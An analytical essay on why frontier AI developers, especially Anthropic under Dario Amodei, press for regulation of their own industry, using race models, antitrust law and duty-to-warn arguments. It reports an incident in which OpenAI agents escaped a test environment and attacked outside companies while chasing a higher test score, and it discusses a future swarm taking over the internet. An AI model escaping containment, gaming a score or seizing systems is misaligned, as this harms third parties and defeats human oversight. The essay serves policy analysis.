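# Why an AI developer might advocate regulation that harms its own commercial interests

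## What needs explaining

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. In the United States, frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Microsoft is close to this group as an investor, a seller of computing power and a builder of its own models. Companies in most industries resist rules that slow them down or add to their costs, and frontier developers have often done the same. Yet some of them also ask governments for such rules and tell the public that their products could do enormous harm.

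In a recent example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law that would limit how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. Its author, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he published it on November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. He had first made the general case for a slower pace in September. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

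### What a rule can cost

A frontier developer sells access to its models. Individuals pay a subscription, and businesses mostly pay according to how much they use. The developer spends heavily to train a model, then earns the money back until customers leave for a better one, often a rival's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic has to meet those commitments even if a regulator has not yet allowed it to release its next model.

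Complying with regulation takes staff to run tests, write risk reports and answer auditors, and the people who can do this well are often the ones who would otherwise be improving the next model. Anthropic's recent reshuffle gives some idea of the scale, though no law required it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following.

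Delaying a new model costs its developer the revenue it would have earned in that time. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and some launches slipped as a result. A listed company also risks a fall in its share price. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before Amodei announced that training of the next model would start at least six weeks late. On the morning of the announcement, the shares were up about 8 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors thought the delay would be ruinous.

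A blocked model is worse than a late one, because customers may already have built on it. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter and so not the strongest source, reports that Legion LegalTech, a San Jose firm, filed a federal complaint after action by the US Commerce Department cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models. The firm's Canadian developers were using Fable to build its product, and it claimed that the loss threatened its existence. The prospect of a block may also do harm. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such reactive intervention has a "chilling effect" on research.

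The cost of liability is harder to estimate. A law can make a developer pay for the harm its models do, and a company would ordinarily insure against that. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Disclosure requirements can also hurt a developer, because published safety procedures and test results can teach competitors something about how the company works. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal from June 2026, would limit this harm in the area of security by having developers describe their security programs publicly only at a high level and give the details to a government agency on request.

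Besides the harms from the rule itself, advocating it can hurt the developer even if no law ever passes. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its public positions on AI could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

### Absolute cost and relative cost

Whether a rule harms a developer depends on the baseline. An absolute cost is a loss compared with what the company would have had without the rule, while a relative cost is a loss compared with its rivals. Much of the argument about motives depends on this difference, and people on both sides tend to conflate the two.

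Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B. If A alone waits six weeks, its lead halves. If a law makes both wait six weeks, A is still three months ahead and has lost only the money that would have come in sooner. More generally, if A starts with a lead of *L* and the two wait for times *a* and *b*, the new lead is *L* − (*a* − *b*). A loses more money the longer it waits, but the change in its lead depends only on *a* − *b*, which is zero when both wait equally long.

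Amodei's reasoning follows this pattern. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was judging the delay by how far it set Anthropic back against its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By his account, then, the rule he wants would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, and might not hurt its position against rivals at all. This reduces the puzzle but does not remove it, because Anthropic could still lose sales, and a regulator with the power to block models may block Anthropic's.

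Anthropic's conduct is consistent with concern about its position relative to competitors. It has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days as a general rule. The Straits Times attributed the difference to investor pressure and the need to keep pace. A company might behave this way because it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down or because it wanted credit for a gesture that required little of it.

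Whether a regulation harms a developer's competitive position also depends on which rivals it is compared with. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American ones are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. An American law that slowed them all equally would leave their order unchanged, but they would lose ground to Chinese developers. The same audit bill is a far smaller burden for a company with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue than for a start-up, so a large developer could lose money under a rule and still gain an advantage over its smaller competitors.

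### Transparency laws and binding laws

The type of law mostly determines which of these costs it imposes. A transparency law makes developers publish their safety practices and report incidents, without giving anyone the power to block a model. A binding law sets conditions for building or releasing a model, and backs them with the power to block, reverse or punish violations.

Anthropic asked for transparency first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the company's proposal of the same name, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take. A law written then might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence, and stricter law could then follow. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.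 By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for binding law, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown what AI could do to computer security. He wanted something like the regulation of aircraft, with independent tests for danger in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research) and a government able to stop or reverse a release.

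This story is coherent but also convenient. Lansing (2026) complains in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but not the stronger California bill that came before it. Complying with a transparency law takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it is a very small burden for a developer that already publishes most of what the law would require. Supporting such a law is therefore weak evidence that a developer is willing to lose money. Supporting binding law is stronger evidence, because binding law can take the developer's product off the market.

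### Warning, endorsing, and backing a bill

People often say that a company "supports regulation" when it has done one of three rather different things.

A company may warn of a danger without asking for anything, and sometimes it has little choice about giving the warning. Anthropic's share filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks to their business, so Anthropic had a legal reason to include the phrase, whatever it believes.

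The developer may have endorsed only law in general. The September replies from the other chief executives do that at most. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Their request also endorses law in general at most, since it names no statute, and they signed as individuals. Amodei's November essay goes further and gives five principles for a law, though he calls it an early outline.

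Or it may have backed a particular bill, which has to specify which models it covers, who tests them, what happens when they fail, and whether states may go further. On that last question, a bill's text can differ greatly from the principle its backer has stated. Amodei wrote in November that federal law should be mainly a floor, which states could build on. A week later he conceded that a leaked federal draft from his own company had gone too far on federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried his reply in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

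A proposed law, however detailed, can itself harm its author's business only if it has some chance of passing. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If she is right, the expected cost of advocating the law is lower than it appears from the proposal's text.

### Turning points

- **May 2023:** Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asks a Senate committee for federal regulation of AI.
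- **May 2023:** Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law that takes effect in 2026.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, as Quartz (2026) reported, and Amodei calls for binding law.
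- **July 2026:** Employees of the leading developers publish their joint request for pacing.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls on the industry and governments to pace the frontier.
- **November 2026:** He outlines a law to that end, with a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

### Six candidate reasons

A developer may want to slow down but stand to lose too much by doing so alone, so it seeks regulation to solve a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting one way but all would be better off if none did. It may believe that it sees a danger outsiders cannot see, and that it owes them a warning. Its owners, directors or staff may want something besides profit; according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The developer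 may seek a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. It may expect to lose now and gain later, for instance by earning customers' trust or by avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry. Warning that a product could endanger the world also signals to buyers that it is powerful. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing" for this reason.

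These reasons can all hold at once, so evidence for one motive is seldom evidence against another. A founder may worry about the danger while the finance department welcomes the barriers to entry, and both may approve the same letter to Congress. The interests of the company and its chief executive can also differ. In the week of Altman's testimony, the Washington Examiner's *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation* argued that regulation might make OpenAI less innovative in the long run and still bring Altman political access and flattering coverage.

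A developer's motive also doesn't settle whether the danger is real or the rule is good. The same article recalls that the big meat packers pressed Theodore Roosevelt for meat inspection because it would reassure their customers. Even if that was their reason, someone would still have to examine the meat to learn whether inspection made it safer. Sincerity doesn't settle the question either, since people can be honestly wrong about what they have built. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections that critics raised to the employees' statement in July, including regulatory capture (control of a rule or a regulator by the industry it is meant to restrain), virtue signalling, and naivety about China. Of these, only the complaint about China bears directly on whether pacing would work. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations instead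 assessed Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI on its merits and concluded that the company had understated the risk.

A developer's motive matters because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them, and outsiders who cannot inspect that evidence have to decide how much to trust what the developer says.

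## Competition that only a common rule can restrain

If competition keeps frontier developers from slowing down, a developer that asks for a law to slow them all is acting out of ordinary self-interest. An example with invented numbers shows when this explanation holds and when it fails.

### Two companies and a penalty

Companies A and B are each deciding how to build their next model. A careful company tests the model at length and holds it back if something looks wrong. A fast company skips most of this. It takes most of the market if its rival is careful, but has a higher risk of an accident. The table shows what each company earns, in arbitrary units, minus its expected accident losses (the chance of each accident times its cost to the company).

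| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| **A is fast** | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B is careful, A earns 9 by being careful and 12 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 2 by being careful and 6 by being fast. So A earns more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 6 each, though each would have earned 9 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of collective action problem, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Promising to be careful doesn't solve the problem, because even if A were certain that B would keep its word, A would still earn 3 more by being fast.

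Suppose a government fines any company that goes fast. Going fast earns A 3 more than being careful if its rival is careful, and 4 more if its rival is fast, so a fine above 4 makes being careful more profitable in both cases. Both companies are then careful, neither pays the fine, and each earns 9 instead of 6. Both would gain by lobbying for the fine, even if they cared only about profit.

A fine between 3 and 4 is less reliable, because A then does better by being careful only if it is confident enough that B will be careful too. With a fine of 3.5, A has to think B is more likely than not to be careful. A weak rule may therefore work only where companies can check on each other.

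### When outsiders bear the losses

When both companies are fast, each takes in 10 and expects to lose 4 to accidents, which gives the 6 in the table. Suppose instead that other people suffer those losses, such as the owners of computers that a model breaks into. Two fast companies then earn 10 each, and two careful ones still earn 9 each. A rule that makes both careful costs each company 1 and saves outsiders a total of 8.

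The companies no longer have a collective action problem, since both are better off racing. A company backs the rule only if it cares enough about the harm to others. If it counts each unit of that harm as equal to losing *w* units of its own profit, it backs the rule when 8*w* > 1, or *w* > 1/8. That requires only a little altruism, but a company with none would oppose the rule.

Real accidents fall between these two cases. If the companies bear a share *k* of accident losses, two fast companies earn 10 − 4*k* each, and even a purely selfish company gains from the rule once *k* is above one-quarter. Strict liability raises *k*, but a very large disaster lowers it because a company can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic's warning that such a disaster may be too large to insure suggests that most of the loss would fall on other people.

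An incident in July 2026 harmed both OpenAI and other companies. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The companies that the agents broke into had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested.

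A developer that says competition forces it to move fast, and asks for regulation of all developers, may therefore be acting out of enlightened self-interest or making a real sacrifice. The request alone doesn't show which, because that depends on who would bear the losses from accidents and how much the company cares about losses to others.

### Two theories of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a more general version in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 −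 *e* if a rival wins safely, where enmity, *e*, is how much the team minds losing.

If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Winning this way gives the runner-up a little less than *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader takes precautions only up to that level. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

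Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when skimping on safety matters more than skill for winning. They were surprised to find that teams also take more risk when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This complicates proposals that rely on openness. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is being careful may reduce risk-taking, but a published measurement showing that the rival is one month behind may increase it. The model is quite simplified, with a single race, one winner and no government. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, so it resembles the first version of the two-company example much more than the second.

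Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what companies could do about the problem themselves. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. They accepted that customers, courts and regulators already give companies some reason to be careful, but argued that these pressures may be too weak, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and regulators lag behind the technology.

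Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five things that make cooperation more likely. In the two-company example, a company is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, if both gain a lot from joint care (the 9), if it loses little when it is careful and its rival isn't (the 2), if it gains little by exploiting a careful rival (the 12), and if a race would hurt them both (the 6). Trust alone can't help with these numbers, because a company gains more by exploiting a careful rival than by being careful too. But if customers punished careless companies enough to bring the 12 down to 8, a company that trusted its rival to be careful would do best by being careful itself. Askell and her colleagues suggested joint research on safety, outside oversight of development, and correcting exaggerated beliefs about how adversarial the race has to be. If they are right, law is one of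 several remedies, and a developer that says it can do nothing without a law is overstating its case.

### The three steps of September 2026

In his September essay, Amodei applied this reasoning to the actual industry and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. AI had been doing much more of this work since about the summer, and he feared that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the result. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

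In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have these abilities, and he thinks spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would also give outsiders time to confirm that the models were safe.

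He then proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

Under a proposal for embedded evaluators, each frontier developer would let a team of outside assessors, such as the evaluation group METR, work inside the company with access like an employee's. The assessors would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately and on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to do the same. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the assessors may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic can remove material for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, but the assessors can say publicly when a removal mattered.

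**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to Parekh, Amodei wants voluntary standards alongside regulation that covers every American frontier developer, so that none loses out by slowing down. He prefers checkpoints. For example, if a model can defeat the common methods of confining it, the developer would have to show that the model has certain certified alignment properties before releasing it. He thought companies could game limits on computing power or on the use of AI in their own research more easily than checkpoints. Even so, the law he outlined in November includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

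Global coordination means that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is feasible, common testing before release would be more difficult, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his view that a modest slowdown gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He thinks a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

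Amodei's claim that coordination would protect commercial advantage fits the first version of the example exactly. When both companies switch from fast to careful, each goes from 6 to 9 and neither gets ahead of the other. The claim fits the second version badly, because there the same switch leaves each company worse off by 1. Amodei's scenario is like the second version, because the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage he fears would fall mostly on people who own no shares in an AI company. If he expects Anthropic to come out no worse, he must be assuming that a disaster would also be very bad for Anthropic, or that customers will wait.

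The first step is different because a company can take it alone. Embedded evaluators take up staff time and may embarrass the company, but they don't let a rival take over the market, as a long delay might. They also give rivals some evidence about whether Anthropic is being careful, so a modest penalty could be enough.

Corporate law doesn't prevent Anthropic from going further alone. As a public benefit corporation, it doesn't have to put its stockholders' returns first. The share registration it filed in October also gives a company organised by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, so outside investors could not vote down a decision to slow. But customers could still leave, and a developer that kept losing them would eventually have no frontier models to apply its caution to.

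### Why the companies can't simply agree

Competition law makes it hard for companies that want to be careful to agree on restraint by contract, without legislation. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. When rival sellers agree to hold back their products, buyers get less for their money, and an agreement to delay new models looks much the same, whatever the motive. After Anthropic raised the idea in June of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) argued that antitrust law might prevent it.

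The mere perception of a possible enforcement action can deter a cautious company from cooperating on safety, according to an analysis published by Lawfare. The analysis suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour for such cooperation, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. Europe offers less protection. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Brussels abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its one informal safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

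Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver in the United States. The government would only have to permit the companies' talks, not join them. A statute that set the pace directly would not need a waiver, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. American courts have also held since the 1960s that competitors may lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law. Rivals are therefore much safer asking Congress for a slower pace than arranging one among themselves, which gives a developer that sincerely wants coordination a legal reason to ask for regulation.

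Companies might also want a waiver for a worse reason. Once they can legally discuss when to release their models, they could use those discussions to keep prices up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own way to structure safety talks. This suspicion applies to the waiver but has little force against a law that imposes a pace on companies without letting them negotiate it.

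### How the rivals replied

The agreement came nine hours later, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), and it covered very different commitments.

Altman went furthest, agreeing that the industry needed to pace frontier development and saying that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Two days later he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the company now writes a safety case (a reasoned argument that a project is acceptably safe) before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. OpenAI also postponed its expected share offering while it continued its safety work.

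Altman's reply is some evidence against the strict version of the collective action argument, which holds that a company trapped in a race can't slow down before its competitors do. But a safety case, though it takes some time to write, seriously delays a training run only if the case fails and OpenAI acts on the failure. A company can write one alone and still need a common rule before it will accept a six-month delay.

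Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but made no commitments. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he both competes with Anthropic and earns money from its growth.

Meta's leaders were divided. Fortune (2026) lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories of the employees' July statement on pacing. In the same week, according to Semafor, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the statement and argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions. If the two-company example described everyone's situation, Zuckerberg should have wanted a common rule too. He may think accidents are less likely than Amodei does, or he may expect to gain from a race that is still open. Either would change the payoffs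 in the example enough to make a common rule unattractive to Meta.

### Companies outside the rule

The example has two companies and one government. If a Chinese developer that the American rule doesn't cover also competes, two careful American companies may end up in the position of the careful company that earns 2.

Amodei accepts this. He argues, in a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American developers lead by *L* months and a law cuts their speed to a fraction *r* of the Chinese speed, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months. A six-month lead would therefore last two years at three-quarters of the Chinese speed and one year at half.

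Amodei's answer is to widen the lead by keeping advanced chips from China and cracking down on smuggling, model theft, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation also weakens the objection a little, because a follower that learns from the leader's models will slow down when the leader does. These measures also help American developers commercially. Critics who think China will simply carry on are unpersuaded, and the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expresses their view.

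Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but says Amodei never explains how a lead in models would become military domination, when drones also need factories, minerals and trained engineers. He also says an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that it must act before it is too late, provoking the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent. If a small Chinese lead would matter less than Amodei fears, American companies have more room to slow than he allows. Foreign competition therefore limits how long a national rule can last and how strict it can be, but doesn't make every national rule pointless.

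### Weak enforcement

A fine works only if companies expect to pay it. If a regulator catches a fast company one time in four, the fine has to exceed 16 to deter as much as a guaranteed fine above 4. The company also has to survive long enough to pay, and a regulator may hesitate to ruin a developer that much of the economy relies on.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues that Amodei's evaluators would be too weak. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He expects outside assessors either to be paid by the industry or to earn a fraction of what the employees beside them earn and eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting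 firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

This is a good objection to the voluntary version that Anthropic adopted in September, but it is weaker against the whole proposal, since Amodei asked governments to require other companies to have embedded evaluators. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, also renewed the company's call for binding law that day. Karpf's worry about pay would still apply under such a law if developers chose and paid their own assessors.

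### A leader that wants to stay ahead

Karpf's main objection is that the leading company should not set the pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that Anthropic is winning the race and that the proposals all benefit it. He also thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share offering.

A leader can gain from a rule that slows everybody equally, even if its lead in months stays the same. Suppose each new generation of models brings a one-in-five chance that a rival overtakes it. The leader's chance of staying in front through five generations is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If a law slows development so that only two generations appear in the same period, the chance rises to 64 percent. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, describes a different advantage that all the frontier developers would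 share. He says that pacing may be sincere but would also give them useful time to reduce the "overhangs" that their advancing models have created.

The wish to freeze the ranking explains Anthropic's position better than it explains Altman's and Musk's replies. A company in second or third place should resist a freeze, yet both men endorsed pacing. Their endorsements required little of them, though, and neither had agreed to a particular law. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a secure leader takes more precautions than a threatened one, so a rule that protected Anthropic's lead could both serve Anthropic and reduce the danger. It would still disadvantage Anthropic's rivals and customers who wanted more choice.

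The reply to Karpf is that Amodei asked governments to act, and a government can set a different pace from the one Anthropic would like. Whether it would do so depends on details the September essay left open, including who decides which abilities trigger a checkpoint and what a developer must prove to pass it. The objection loses most of its force if a public agency makes those decisions and can stop Anthropic's own next model, but if Congress copies the thresholds from Anthropic's proposals, the leading company will have set the pace.

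## The argument that developers have to warn

Even a developer with no competitors could have a reason to speak up about its products, because it may know something that other people need to know. Amodei gave this reason on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he said that Anthropic had a "duty to warn the world" and that he would go on speaking despite the risk to the company. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

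1. A frontier developer finds out what its models can do, and how they go wrong, before anyone outside does.
2. Legislators and the public can't prepare for a danger they don't know about.
3. Making a law takes years, while models change in months.
4. So if developers keep quiet until the harm is obvious, society won't be ready for it.
5. Anyone who expects serious harm to others, and can reduce it by speaking, should speak even at some cost.
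6. So a developer that expects its technology to do serious harm should say so, even if its business suffers.

A duty to warn doesn't by itself require developers to ask for regulation, but it leads fairly easily to transparency laws, which make every developer disclose what a conscientious one would disclose anyway. Binding law needs the further premise that the developer shouldn't be the one to decide what to do about the danger. Amodei accepts this premise too. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* that Amodei objected on television to "these decisions being made by a few companies". When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had.

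### Duties to warn in law and ethics

Premise 5 has a counterpart in product law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many American courts follow, treats a product as defective if its maker didn't give a reasonable warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Even after the sale, a seller has to warn people if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify those who are exposed and probably unaware, it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

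A developer whose model can help someone make a biological weapon clearly meets the conditions about knowledge and seriousness. The conditions about the audience are harder to apply, because everyone is exposed and an ordinary person who hears the warning can't do much about it. Governments can act on the warning, for instance by stockpiling vaccines or restricting the model. So if product law is a good guide, developers should aim their warnings mainly at governments. Product law is only an analogy, since courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

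The law sometimes expects people to warn others even when doing so harms their own interests or their clients'. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean breaking the patient's confidence to warn the victim.

AI companies already publish something like a warning label, the system card, which describes a model's training and what went wrong in testing. Quanta Magazine (2026) complained that companies present these cards as though the law required them, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-4 left the human prompts and interventions out of a frightening story about the model. California's SB 53 now requires some of this reporting, but developers still decide much of what they disclose. A duty to warn includes a duty to be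 accurate, so a developer would breach it by exaggerating a danger as well as by hiding one.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold much private information about the risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and have financial reasons to withhold it. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels fail. The previous month, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

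The letter supports premise 1, but it is uncomfortable for chief executives who claim a duty to warn. The people who know most about a danger are often engineers, and their employer may stop them from talking. A developer that sincerely accepted the argument would want its staff to be free to warn too, including about the developer.

### When to warn and when to legislate

Premise 3 is about timing. In the July 2025 interview, Amodei said that people misjudge exponential growth, because something that doubles every six months is only one-sixteenth of the way to a given level two years before reaching it. At that rate, if a law takes three years to pass, legislators have to start when the AI's ability is at 1/64 of the level that worries them. The ability probably looks trivial at that point, so somebody has to tell them that it will keep growing.

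But a law written that early may be bad. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change its course but doesn't know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so widespread that control is slow and expensive. Amodei adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well.

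He had seen a small version of this at his own company, Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for testing and safeguarding its models. He says that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

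Anthropic therefore asked first for measures that would produce information and keep options open. These included transparency laws, export controls on chips, and better data on AI's effects on jobs. In January 2026, Amodei still called transparency legislation "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but five months later he wanted the government to be able to block a model.

Mythos Preview's effect on computer security changed his mind, because he thought it put banks, infrastructure and national security at risk. He also expected biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from models acting on their own. He held back from harsher rules, like those governments apply to nuclear material, until there was evidence that AI required them.

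This is a reasonable way to handle the dilemma, but Mythos Preview was evidence about only one of the four dangers his proposed law would cover. His rule is to wait until a risk has a definite shape, so the case for including the other three was weaker. He could reply that some harms are too severe to wait for, and he does say that biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. But severity could then have justified binding law before 2026 as well.

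The other problem is that waiting for evidence is hard to reconcile with premise 3. If a law takes years and the evidence arrives only months before the danger, the law will be late. Amodei concedes that early government action is already at least a year behind. Congress could avoid some of this delay by creating an agency early and letting it set the detailed requirements once the risks were clearer. One drawback is that officials might receive broad powers before anyone knew what the powers were for.

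### The job-loss warnings

In his best-known warning, in May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. VandeHei and Allen (2025), in *Axios AM*, quote his reason, which is close to premise 5. He said that the makers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that most of the workers at risk were unaware of it.

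He also suggested a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. At Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the tax would come to about $500 million a quarter. Rivals would pay it too, so Anthropic's cost relative to theirs would be much smaller.

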